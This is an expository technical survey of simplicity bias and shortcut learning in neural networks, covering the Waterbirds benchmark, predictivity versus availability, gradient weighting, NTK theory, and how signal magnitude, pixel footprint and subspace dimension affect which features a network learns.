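# What makes a feature easy in theories of simplicity-biased feature learning

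## Features, shortcuts and the question of what is easy to learn

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. When several properties of the examples would each predict the right answer, a trained network often relies on one and makes little use of the others. Researchers usually call this tendency to rely on what is simple, or easy to learn, "simplicity bias". They have used it to explain both why networks do well on new data and why they fail when conditions change, but they have not agreed on what makes a property easy to learn.

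The Waterbirds dataset shows the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network, ResNet50, learned to classify every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was only 60.0%.

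The bird always determines the label, while the background matches the label in only 95% of images. The network still relied on the background, even though the bird is the better predictor. It must have used the bird too, because a classifier that used only the background would get nearly every mismatched image wrong, and the network did better than that.

The problem persists in models newer than the networks of 2019. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) includes a case in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, correctly labels a water ouzel by relying on the surrounding water. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is a benchmark that tests large vision-language models for similar dependence on backgrounds and co-occurring objects.

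### Features, predictivity and availability

A feature, in the broad sense, is a function of the input that carries information about the label. In a photograph of a bird, the presence of water in the background and the shape of the bill are both features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) uses nearly this definition. Other papers use narrower ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as one coordinate of the input or one block of coordinates, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a direction computed from the network's gradients. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether networks ignore a feature while examining different objects.

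The core feature, here the bird, is the one people want the network to use. A shortcut feature, here the background, is a rival that predicts the label in training but may fail elsewhere. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) say the field has no unified definition of a shortcut and list three in current use. The first defines a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data distribution changes, the second as one with no causal link to the label, and the third as one that is fragile under small adversarial changes to the input. They add that a shortcut should be easy to learn. That condition suits their purpose, but it makes "networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts are easy" true by definition. Without it, a shortcut's easiness still has to be explained.

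*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is the fraction of training examples on which the feature alone gives the right label, so it is 0.95 for the background and 1 for the bird. Availability is how readily a model extracts and uses a feature, apart from its predictivity.

Predictivity can be measured by counting, but availability has no generally accepted formula. In natural images, Hermann and colleagues infer that the background is the more available feature if a network depends on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. If availability is only inferred this way, it describes the network's preference without explaining it. An explanation requires specifying in advance which property of a feature makes it available.

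### How training weighs each example

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. For an input x the network produces one number, the logit f(x). Its sign gives the predicted class and its size the confidence, so y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is also known as the logistic loss, charges each example

log(1 + exp(−y f(x))).

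The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. Gradient descent lowers the total loss step by step. At each step it computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters a short distance downhill. In practice each step usually uses only a subset of the data, called a mini-batch (reviewed in Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*).

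Differentiating the loss gives the pull of a single example on the parameters. It is proportional to

y · 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))) · ∇f(x),

where ∇f(x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the logit fastest. The middle factor is the gradient weight, and it equals the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong class.

| y f(x) | Probability of the right class | Loss | Gradient weight |
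|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

A picture's weight in training depends only on its logit, whichever feature produced it, and is about 75 times smaller at a logit of 5 than at 0. Once the water in a mallard picture has raised the logit to 5, that picture contributes almost nothing to learning the mallard's shape.

The Waterbirds proportions illustrate the effect. Suppose a model f = a·background + c·bird is trained on 100 images, with each feature equal to +1 or −1. The background matches the label on 95 images, and the bird matches it on all 100. At the start both coefficients are zero and every image has weight 0.5, so the total upward pull on c is 50. If the model then learns the background alone, a settles at log(95/5), about 2.94. At that point the 95 ordinary images have weight 0.05 and the 5 exceptions have weight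 0.95, so their opposing pulls on a cancel. Their pulls on c are all upward and total 9.5, down from 50.

The pull towards the bird has fallen to 19% of its starting value, and the 5 exceptions account for half of what remains. If the background had matched the label on all 100 images, a would have kept growing, and the pull on c would have fallen to 0.67 by the time the logits reached 5. Unlike this two-coefficient model, a large network can also memorise the exceptions one by one, which would be consistent with the perfect training accuracy and poor worst-case test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues observed.

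### Lazy and rich training

A gradient step on one example also changes the model's outputs on other examples. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced in Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler's *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), measures how much. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′), the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters. When that product is large and positive, a step that raises the logit on x also raises the logit on x′.

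In the lazy regime, which occurs in very wide networks under standard scaling, the parameters and internal representations barely change during training, and the NTK keeps its initial value. Lavie and colleagues explain that training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. A theorist can therefore work out from the untrained network which features will be easy to learn. In the rich regime, the representations change during training and the kernel adapts to the task, so a feature that was hard to extract at the start may become easier.

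Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a single scale that connects these two regimes for wide networks. The size of the updates to the hidden representations determines where a network falls on this scale, and at finite width, behaviour changes smoothly along it. Practical networks often operate far from the lazy end, so applying a theorem about lazy training to them requires separate evidence.

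### What easiness is supposed to explain

Theories use easiness to explain which feature a network learns first, which one the trained model relies on, and whether one feature suppresses another.

The feature a network learns first may not be the one it finally relies on. On a task with coloured digits, Li and colleagues found that the network learned colour early in training, but the digit itself became dominant later. Measuring how quickly a network learns a feature therefore does not establish whether the final model will use it. Measuring what the network represents does not establish this either. Lampinen and colleagues train networks to report several features through separate outputs, and they distinguish how strongly the internal activity reflects a feature from whether the network computes it correctly.

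One feature suppresses another if the network learns less of the second than it would in a training run where the first was absent or weaker. A network could learn the water first and rely on it most without any suppression, if it would have learned the bird's shape just as slowly without the water. Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for suppression, based on the shrinking gradient weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later restated it in terms of a feature's strength, a quantity from NTK theory.

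In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) use a different baseline for suppression. They call a feature suppressed when a linear classifier recovers it less accurately from the trained network than from the untrained one. A feature can be suppressed in this sense simply because the task does not need it, even if no other feature competes with it.

Shah and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling it, which means replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random and leaving everything else unchanged. This preserves the feature's overall distribution but removes its connection with the label. If the two classes are equally common and accuracy falls to 50%, the model was getting no usable help from the other features. If accuracy does not change, the model can classify just as accurately without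 the feature. They also shuffle all the other features while leaving this one intact, and they compare logits as well as accuracy.

The logits matter because a model can rely on a feature without any effect on its accuracy. Suppose a trained model computes f = 3·background + 4·bird, again with values of +1 and −1. Shuffling the backgrounds never changes a decision, because the bird has the larger weight, so accuracy stays perfect. But the logit of a waterbird drops from 7 to 1 when the background changes from lake to forest.

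Shuffling requires a way to change one feature and nothing else. This is possible in synthetic data by construction, and in Waterbirds because the birds and backgrounds come from separate pictures, but it is rarely possible in ordinary photographs. Measuring reliance on a feature also doesn't establish how much is too much, because the best possible classifier may use both features when both are noisy. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the optimal classifier's reliance from the network's and call the difference shortcut bias. They probe their models with a grid of artificial inputs instead of shuffling.

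### Six meanings of easy

Six notions of easiness recur in the theories:

- Signal magnitude: a feature is easy when it appears at a large scale in the input or in the network's representation.
- Input dimension: a feature is easy when it occupies few dimensions of the input or, on a rival view, when many dimensions repeat it.
- Margin: a feature is easy when it leaves a wide gap between the classes.
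- Degree of nonlinearity: a feature is easy when a straight boundary, or one with few straight pieces, is enough to read the label from it.
- Noise level: a feature is easy when little random variation obscures its relation to the label.
- Linear decodability: a feature is easy when a linear classifier can already recover it from the untrained network.

In Waterbirds, a lake behind a gull may well be easy to learn in several of these senses at once, so experiments on Waterbirds alone cannot separate them. Much of the research uses artificial data for this reason.

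*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes another measure of simplicity, based on frequency, meaning how rapidly a function varies. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, count the bits needed to describe a model plus the bits needed to record the labels given its predictions. Only the bits for the labels increase with the number of examples, so on their account the favoured feature can change as the dataset grows.

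Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, rank features by how much computation gradient training needs to learn them. This is nearly circular as an explanation of which feature a network learns first, but it leaves open what happens when two features compete.

Researchers acknowledge that they disagree about what makes a feature simple. In 2020 Shah and colleagues wrote that the precise notion of simplicity "remains vague", and proposed measuring it by counting linear pieces. In 2024 Qiu and colleagues found "drastically different notions" of easiness in the literature, and contrasted that count with work that grades features by the amount or variance of their noise. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, still reported "no consensus on the definition" of simple. His own experiments use the length of a bit string as the measure.

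Paren suspects that the disagreement matters less than it seems. He thinks all the measures he lists correspond in some way to the information needed to describe a function, so they should tend to agree outside carefully constructed examples. That may be true of linear pieces, frequency and description length, but it is harder to believe about magnitude. Multiplying one input coordinate by ten makes its magnitude and the gap it leaves between the classes ten times larger, but doesn't change the number of linear pieces needed to classify by it or its noise relative to its signal.

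## Signal magnitude

Multiplying an input coordinate by ten adds no information about the label, since a model can undo the change by dividing that coordinate's weight by ten. But gradient descent learns the enlarged coordinate faster. A linear model with squared loss is enough to show why.

### How scale sets the speed of learning

Let the model be f(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the input coordinates, and let the loss be half the average of (f(x) − y)². The gradient for each weight is the average product of the error, f(x) − y, and the corresponding coordinate. If a coordinate is three times larger, its weight therefore changes three times faster. Each change in the weight also has three times the effect on the output, because the model multiplies the weight by the coordinate, so the feature's contribution to the output grows nine times faster.

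With many coordinates, the same calculation applies along the singular directions of the training inputs. These are perpendicular directions in input space along which a linear model learns independently, and the singular value s of a direction is the root-mean-square size of the inputs along it. For small steps, the error along a direction decays as

exp(−η s² t),

where η is the step size and t the number of steps. With η = 0.01, about 1% of the error remains after 50 steps along a direction with s = 3, but 61% remains along a direction with s = 1.

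Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, give the full path of each weight, which they credit to a 2013 analysis by Saxe and colleagues. If the directions in which the inputs vary line up with those that correlate with the labels, and training starts from zero, the weight along a direction is

(s_yx / s_xx) · (1 − exp(−η s_xx t)).

Here s_xx is s², the square of the feature's scale, and s_yx is the average product of the label and the input along that direction. The weight converges to s_yx/s_xx at a rate proportional to s_xx. Tripling the feature's scale multiplies s_yx by 3 and s_xx by 9, so the final weight falls to a third, which exactly offsets the larger input. The feature therefore reaches the same contribution in a ninth of the time.

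The same law holds for wide networks in the lazy regime, with an NTK eigenvalue in place of s² (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*).

### When speed turns into reliance

A faster feature gains a lasting advantage if its rival carries exactly the same information. Suppose two coordinates are a₁z and a₂z, where z is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. Both weights start at zero, and at every step both see the same error. The first weight moves in proportion to a₁ and the second in proportion to a₂, so the weights stay in the ratio a₁ to a₂ throughout training. Each weight then multiplies its own coordinate, and the two features share the output in the ratio

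a₁² to a₂².

With scales of 3 and 1, the final weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and the features supply 90% and 10% of the output. If the smaller feature had been trained alone, the model would have learned it slowly, but it would eventually have supplied all of the output. The larger feature has therefore suppressed it, in the sense of the previous section. The ratio doesn't depend on the squared loss, because any loss that depends only on the output gives both weights the same error signal.

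The weights divide this way because many pairs fit these labels perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The weights (0.3, 0.1) have a sum of squares of 0.10, against 0.11 for using the larger feature alone and 1 for using the smaller one alone. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives a short proof for least squares in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the result geometrically, since gradient steps only move the weights along combinations of the training inputs. Here, that means w₁ − 3w₂ never changes, so starting from weights where it isn't zero would lead to a different division. *Features are fate* (2024) proves that deep linear networks reach the same solution when their initial weights are close to zero.

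If training has no regularisation and runs to convergence, the advantage disappears once the two features differ on some examples, because there is then only one least-squares solution and its predictions don't depend on the scale of the inputs. The table gives each feature's contribution to the output (its weight times its scale), calculated for a linear model with squared loss using the Waterbirds proportions, with each feature again equal to +1 or −1 before scaling.

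| Step size × number of steps | Background at scale 1: background, bird | Background at scale 3: background, bird |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.35, 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |

At the first checkpoint, the model with the enlarged background misclassifies every waterbird on land, because the background's 0.71 outweighs the bird's 0.23. The other model already classifies these images correctly. By the last checkpoint, neither model relies on the background.

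Scale can therefore affect the finished model if training stops early. Early stopping also behaves much like ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and so favours large features, because they need only small weights. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, match a training time t to a ridge penalty of 1/t and prove that the early-stopped model's risk is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. In practice, training usually runs for a finite number of steps with some regularisation, so the condition under which scale has no final effect rarely holds exactly, even for linear models.

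### Varying scale and predictivity separately

To find out what happens in nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could change a feature's scale without changing its predictivity. Each example starts from a label y, equal to +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, or latents:

z_s = y μ_s + noise, and z_c = y μ_c + noise.

The subscripts stand for shortcut and core. The noise terms in the two latents each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of a latent is the best guess of the label from that latent alone, so μ determines predictivity. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and 1.04 gives 0.85.

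The network doesn't see the latents. It receives a vector of d = 100 numbers,

x = a_s w_s z_s + a_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors a_s and a_c are the amplifications. Raising a_s enlarges the shortcut's signal and its noise together, so the shortcut predicts the label exactly as well as before. Hermann and colleagues intend amplification to cover both a larger range of values and repeated copies of a feature. They also vary a second factor, nesting, which hides a latent behind random nonlinear layers.

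They measure reliance on a grid of 900 artificial inputs, formed from 30 evenly spaced values of each latent. If ŷ is the model's decision on each input, coded as 0 or 1, then

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ),

with n = 900. A model that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. To get the shortcut bias, they subtract the score of the optimal classifier, which they obtain by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two Gaussian classes. At predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, this classifier weights the core latent about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut latent. Amplification has no effect on these optimal weights.

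In the main experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 3,200 examples for 100 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent and squared loss. The network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The researchers held the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's predictivity and the ratio a_s/a_c, which went up to 64. They averaged the results over 10 runs.

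When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues show one network with a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern also appeared when they changed the correlation between the latents to 0.4 or 0.8. They report a similar bias in an image network when one of two objects covers more pixels.

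Architecture affected the size of the bias. At an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. In another comparison, both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the ratio was 32, and only the activation function of a two-layer network varied. A single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) was enough to create a bias, whereas linear networks had relatively little.

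The least-squares argument predicts the result for linear networks. The two latents are correlated but not redundant, so the least-squares solution is unique at any amplification, and for two balanced classes it points in the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. The bias in nonlinear networks needs another explanation. Incomplete training may account for some of it, because by the s² rule a ratio of 64 makes the core feature about 4,000 times slower to learn, and every run lasted 100 epochs. But the linear networks were much less biased under the same imbalance, so nonlinearity probably has its own effect.

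### What the theorems establish

Hermann and colleagues explain that effect using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Their theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer in the lazy regime. They write the kernel in terms of its eigenfunctions, which the network learns independently, each at its own rate.

Two approximations make the calculation possible. The first replaces averages over each class with values at its centre, which assumes that the covariance within each class is small. The second replaces the exact ReLU kernel, as a function of the cosine u between two inputs, with the quadratic 0.265 · (1 + u)². The fit is close, though for perpendicular inputs the quadratic gives 0.27 and the exact kernel gives 0.32.

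They then ask how the prediction would change if they multiplied the class mean of feature i by a factor b_i. They compute the alignment between the old and new prediction functions, a normalised inner product that equals 1 when the two are proportional. The model's sensitivity to feature i, ζ_i, is the m-th derivative of this alignment with respect to b_i, taken at b₁ = b₂ = 1. If |ζ₁| is larger than |ζ₂| whenever a₁ is larger than a₂, the model is biased towards the more available feature.

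Under their Theorem 3, |ζ₁| − |ζ₂| is zero in a linear network for every m and all amplifications. Under Theorem 4, the difference in a ReLU network is zero for m from 1 to 8, and at m = 9 it is a positive number times

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

The direction of the availability bias is therefore the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) · (a₁ − a₂),

where a positive sign means a bias towards the more amplified feature. If the features are equally predictive, μ₁ = μ₂ and the sign is positive whenever the amplifications differ. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the sign becomes positive once the weaker predictor's amplification is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. Below that ratio the bias favours the better predictor. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias. A difference that first appears in the ninth derivative could be very small, so the evidence that the effect is large comes from the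 experiments.

Theorem 3 is also weaker than the phrase "no availability bias" suggests. Under the small-covariance approximation, the linear kernel has a single eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Changing b₁ or b₂ can therefore only stretch or shrink the prediction, and the normalisation removes this, so the alignment stays at 1 and all its derivatives are zero. The prediction itself still depends on scale. In terms of the latents, it is proportional to

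a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂,

so with equal predictivity and scales of 3 and 1, the larger feature has nine times the weight of the smaller one. This is the sharing rule for redundant features, and it appears here for the same reason. If the spread within each class is negligible, every example in a class sits at nearly the same point, and either feature could do the other's work. The low bias of the linear networks in the experiments follows from least squares on scattered data, and Theorem 3 doesn't establish it.

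Lim and colleagues call the small-covariance assumption "somewhat risky" because examples in real datasets scatter widely around their cluster centres. In their own linear analysis, a larger cluster mean speeds up learning but reduces the feature's final weight. Hermann and colleagues tested their approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 training examples. The quadratic kernel and the exact ReLU kernel showed the same trend, which supports the quadratic approximation. But the noise in this test had a standard deviation of 0.01, with one class mean at 1 and the other at 0.1 or 10. In the vector experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and the core feature's mean was 1.28, so the test provides little evidence about data as scattered as in those experiments.

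The bias in Hermann and colleagues' Theorem 4 depends on the product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ fixes its predictivity. The product therefore combines availability with predictivity, although Hermann and colleagues object that strength, the quantity used in gradient starvation theory, confounds the two. In the input, aμ is half the distance between the two class centres along the feature's direction. It can be large because the feature is strongly amplified or because it separates the classes well. The experiments can vary a and μ independently because the researchers generated the data. Someone who measures only the distance between class centres in a real dataset can't tell whether a large distance comes from amplification or predictivity.

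### Contribution to the gradient

Some theories define easiness by what happens in training and treat scale as only one of its causes. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) calls a feature easy to learn when its relative contribution to the gradient updates is large.

In the 100 Waterbirds-like images from the previous section, the bird's coefficient starts with a pull of 50 and the background's with a pull of 45, because 5 images pull the background's coefficient down. By this measure the bird is slightly easier. If the background appears at three times the scale, its pull rises to 135. Its effect on the outputs is then about eight times the bird's, because the scale enters a second time. The definition thus combines scale with predictivity, much as Theorem 4 does.

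It also includes frequency, and in the model that Shen and colleagues analyse, frequency does most of the work. Each of their n images is a collection of patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, all of the same magnitude, and another contains random noise specific to that image. If feature k appears in a fraction p_k of the images, a two-layer convolutional network learns it in a time of roughly

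1 / (σ₀^(q−2) p_k),

where σ₀ is the size of the initial weights and q, which is at least 3, is the power to which the activation function raises small inputs. A feature that is ten times rarer takes ten times longer.

The network can also fit an image by memorising its noise, which takes a time of about n / (σ₀^(q−2) σ^q) for noise of size σ. To learn a feature before this happens, the network needs the feature's frequency p_k to be well above σ^q/n. The required frequency therefore depends on the magnitude of the noise. When q = 3, doubling the noise makes memorisation eight times faster, so a feature must be eight times as common to be learned first.

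Shen and colleagues use this to explain data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. If most cows in the training images face right, a network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left. Adding mirror images makes both directions equally common, so the network can learn both before it starts to memorise. In an experiment on images with an added spurious feature, randomly shifting that feature by up to two pixels each epoch significantly improved test performance. The proofs assume very high-dimensional inputs, but the experiments include deeper networks.

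Scale and frequency can offset each other in linear models as well. Vasudeva and colleagues consider data in which each class has its own mean direction. The learning rate for a class of frequency p and mean size μ is proportional to μ²p + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. A class that is one-ninth as frequent as another but has a mean three times as large is therefore learned at the same speed.

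Defining easiness by gradient contribution covers all these cases, but a feature's contribution changes during training. Once the model fits most images using the background, the background contributes less to the gradient and the bird's share grows. A feature that counts as hard at the first step may therefore count as easy later, although the data are the same.

### Optimisers that remove the effect of scale

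The gradient's dependence on scale affects learning only if the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, preserves it. Muon, an optimiser recently adopted for some large language models, largely removes it by setting all non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's update to approximately 1. The weights then move about equally far in directions where the gradient is strong and directions where it is weak.

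Vasudeva and colleagues analyse spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon, on a linear model. It learns every component at the same rate until each reaches its final value, whereas ordinary gradient descent learns the dominant components first. Both methods end at the same solution. The researchers also trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time. Colour dominated the largest components of these images, and digit shape appeared in smaller ones. Muon was more accurate than two comparison optimisers on the digits whose colour did not match the label, especially early in training.

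Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that learning features at equal rates can also do harm. They added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that depended on the digit, so that both the pixel and the digit's shape predicted the label. They trained a convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent and another with Muon, then tested both on digits without the pixel. At low pixel intensities, gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy because it learned the digit's shape first and relied on it alone for longer. At high intensities, Muon reached the higher peak because the pixel had become the dominant feature for gradient descent, while Muon still learned both features at once.

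Changing the pixel's intensity didn't change its predictivity or position, so the result is fairly direct evidence that magnitude affects feature use in a nonlinear network. But magnitude alone doesn't determine how easy a feature is. At the original intensity, the network trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit, while the one trained with Muon on the same images relied more on the pixel.

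## Input dimension

A feature also grows larger when it appears in more places. In Waterbirds, a lake fills thousands of pixels and a bird's bill only a few, so the lake may be easier to learn even if it is no brighter. But other researchers call a feature easy when a model needs only a few dimensions of the input to use it, which sounds like the opposite claim. The word "dimension" covers three different quantities here:

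- The footprint of a feature is the number of input coordinates that carry it. A larger footprint makes a feature easier.
- The subspace dimension of a predictor is the number of independent input directions on which its decisions depend. A smaller one makes the predictor simpler.
- The noise dimension is the number of coordinates that carry no information about the label. A larger one makes the useful features harder to find.

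### Footprint

Suppose that k coordinates each equal az, where z is +1 or −1 and a is the amplitude. In a linear model with squared loss, a single coordinate's contribution to the output grows at a speed proportional to a². With k copies, the speeds add up to ka². The copies therefore act like one coordinate of amplitude

a√k.

Sixteen pixels at amplitude 0.5 are equivalent to one pixel at amplitude 2, including in the size of the weights they need. For k pixels at amplitude a to supply an output of 1, each weight must be 1/(ka), so the squared weights sum to 1/(ka²), the same as for a single pixel at amplitude a√k. Two redundant features that cover k₁ and k₂ pixels at amplitudes a₁ and a₂ therefore share the output in the ratio k₁a₁² to k₂a₂².

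The rule extends to deep networks because the k copies form a vector of length a√k, and a rotation of the input space can turn that vector onto a single axis. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that such a rotation doesn't affect what a fully connected network of any depth learns, if its first-layer weights start from a Gaussian distribution and it trains by stochastic gradient descent. The first layer uses an input only through inner products with its weights, so when the data rotate, the gradient steps rotate with them. The Gaussian distribution of the initial weights is the same in every direction.

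The proof doesn't cover optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately, such as Adam. A simplified form of Adam moves every weight by the same amount at each step, however small its gradient. The contribution of k copies then grows in proportion to ka, so sixteen pixels at 0.5 act like one pixel at 8. A convolutional network gives a similar result even with ordinary gradient descent. It applies the same filter weight at every position, and if it sums the results, that weight effectively multiplies kaz. In both cases, spreading a feature over more pixels helps it more than the √k rule predicts.

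Hermann and colleagues tested footprint using synthetic images of 224 × 224 pixels, each containing a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut latent set the circle's colour, and the core latent set the square's. They varied the circle's area from one to five times a base of 400 pixels and trained a ResNet-18 with Adam. When both colours had a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut bias grew with the circle's area. At an area ratio of 4, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. Because the objects are placed at random, no fixed set of pixels carries either colour, so the √k rule doesn't strictly apply, although a filter that scans the whole image still detects the larger object at more positions.

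This experiment built on *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022), which tested networks on images containing objects with opposing labels. The networks tended to predict the label of the object that covered more pixels. When the pixel counts were equal, the networks had no general preference between shape, colour and texture. The well-known tendency of image networks to classify by texture may therefore be partly because texture usually covers so much of an image.

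### Shrinking the background in Waterbirds

Hermann and colleagues then changed the footprints of the bird and background in Waterbirds images. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99, varied the background's, and tested the networks on images in which the bird and background indicated opposite labels. In one set of experiments, they enlarged the bird, which also hides part of the background. In another, they divided the image into a 3 × 3 grid with the bird in the centre and deleted one to eight of the surrounding cells. Both changes made the networks classify more of the conflicting images by the bird. The same happened with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then frozen except for its final layer.

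Deleting cells is the cleaner test because it leaves the bird untouched, but it can also remove information about the background. If a lake is visible in only two of the eight cells, deleting those two makes the background uninformative as well as smaller. Patches of a real lake differ from one another, so seeing more of them makes the identification more reliable, whereas identical copies of one number add amplitude but no information. The Waterbirds results therefore support a footprint effect less directly than the circles and squares do.

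A large footprint also isn't necessary for a feature to dominate. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own pixel position and colour. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified only 15.56% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training. When the researchers made the same pixel changes to other images, the network assigned 72% of those images to the pixel's class.

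Although the pixel is tiny, its signal is large and almost free of noise, because Wu and colleagues chose each position and colour to differ as much and as consistently as possible from the original images of the class. By the √k rule, one pixel that changes by 1 gives as strong a signal as 100 pixels that each change by 0.1. Lim and colleagues found something similar when they added a 3 × 3 patch to one corner of images of handwritten digits. The NTK features with the largest eigenvalues, which a network in the lazy regime learns fastest, were concentrated on the patch. The digit covers more pixels, but its strokes fall in different places from one image to the next, and only coordinates that vary together count towards k.

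Text has a counterpart to footprint, which is how much of a passage a property runs through. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, describes classifiers that learned from passages in which two properties always occurred together, such as Spanish with computer code and English with prose. The classifiers were then tested on the opposite combinations to see which property each followed. Properties that run through a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest of the 37 studied. For a linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activity averaged over the passage, a property's strength closely matched how far it moved that average. Properties that run through the whole passage should therefore be strong, because a property present in every word moves the average further than one present in a few. The match was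 weaker when the language model itself was fine-tuned. The post's author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong.

### Subspace dimension

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity by the directions that a trained model uses. Let P be a projection that keeps the part of an input lying in some k-dimensional subspace, and let P⊥ keep the rest. A model f with d-dimensional inputs has low-dimensional simplicity bias if there is a P that meets three conditions:

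- k is much smaller than d.
- For random examples x and x′, the model gives the mixed input Px + P⊥x′ the same label as x with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
- A new model trained only on P⊥x has an accuracy within ε₂ of the original model's.

Both ε₁ and ε₂ must be small. The mixing test resembles the shuffling test of Shah and colleagues, but it swaps directions instead of individual coordinates. The last condition matters because ignoring useless directions is efficient, and a model counts as biased only if it ignores directions that would have supported a good classifier.

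Subspace dimension is the number of input directions a model depends on, which can be smaller than the number of features it uses. A linear classifier for two classes always has a subspace dimension of 1, because it reduces the input to one weighted sum. The model f = background + bird, for example, uses both features equally but depends on a single direction, so a low subspace dimension doesn't establish that a model relies too little on the bird.

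Morwani and colleagues prove that the bias occurs in data whose coordinates are independent given the label. The first coordinate separates the classes linearly, with values of at least γ in the positive class and at most −γ in the negative class. No single threshold on any other coordinate separates the classes, because its values include 0 in the negative class and both −1 and +1 in the positive class. At least one of these coordinates still determines the label perfectly through a nonlinear rule.

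Their Theorem 4.1 concerns an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer in the rich regime. If γ is at least 1 and the data have bounded density and support, the classifier with the largest margin is proportional to

max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁).

The classifier depends on x₁ alone, however many nonlinear coordinates there are. An earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach implies that gradient training with cross-entropy loss reaches this classifier if it converges. The nonlinear coordinates can't combine into a stronger signal as copies do, because within the positive class each can be +1 or −1 independently of the others, so their weighted sum can cancel.

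The condition on γ puts a gap of at least 2 between the classes along the first coordinate, while the gap along any other coordinate is at most 1. The favoured feature, besides being linear, therefore separates the classes at least twice as widely as any other coordinate. Shrinking the first coordinate tenfold could break the condition without changing how many dimensions any predictor needs, so the theorem doesn't isolate the effect of dimension from that of magnitude.

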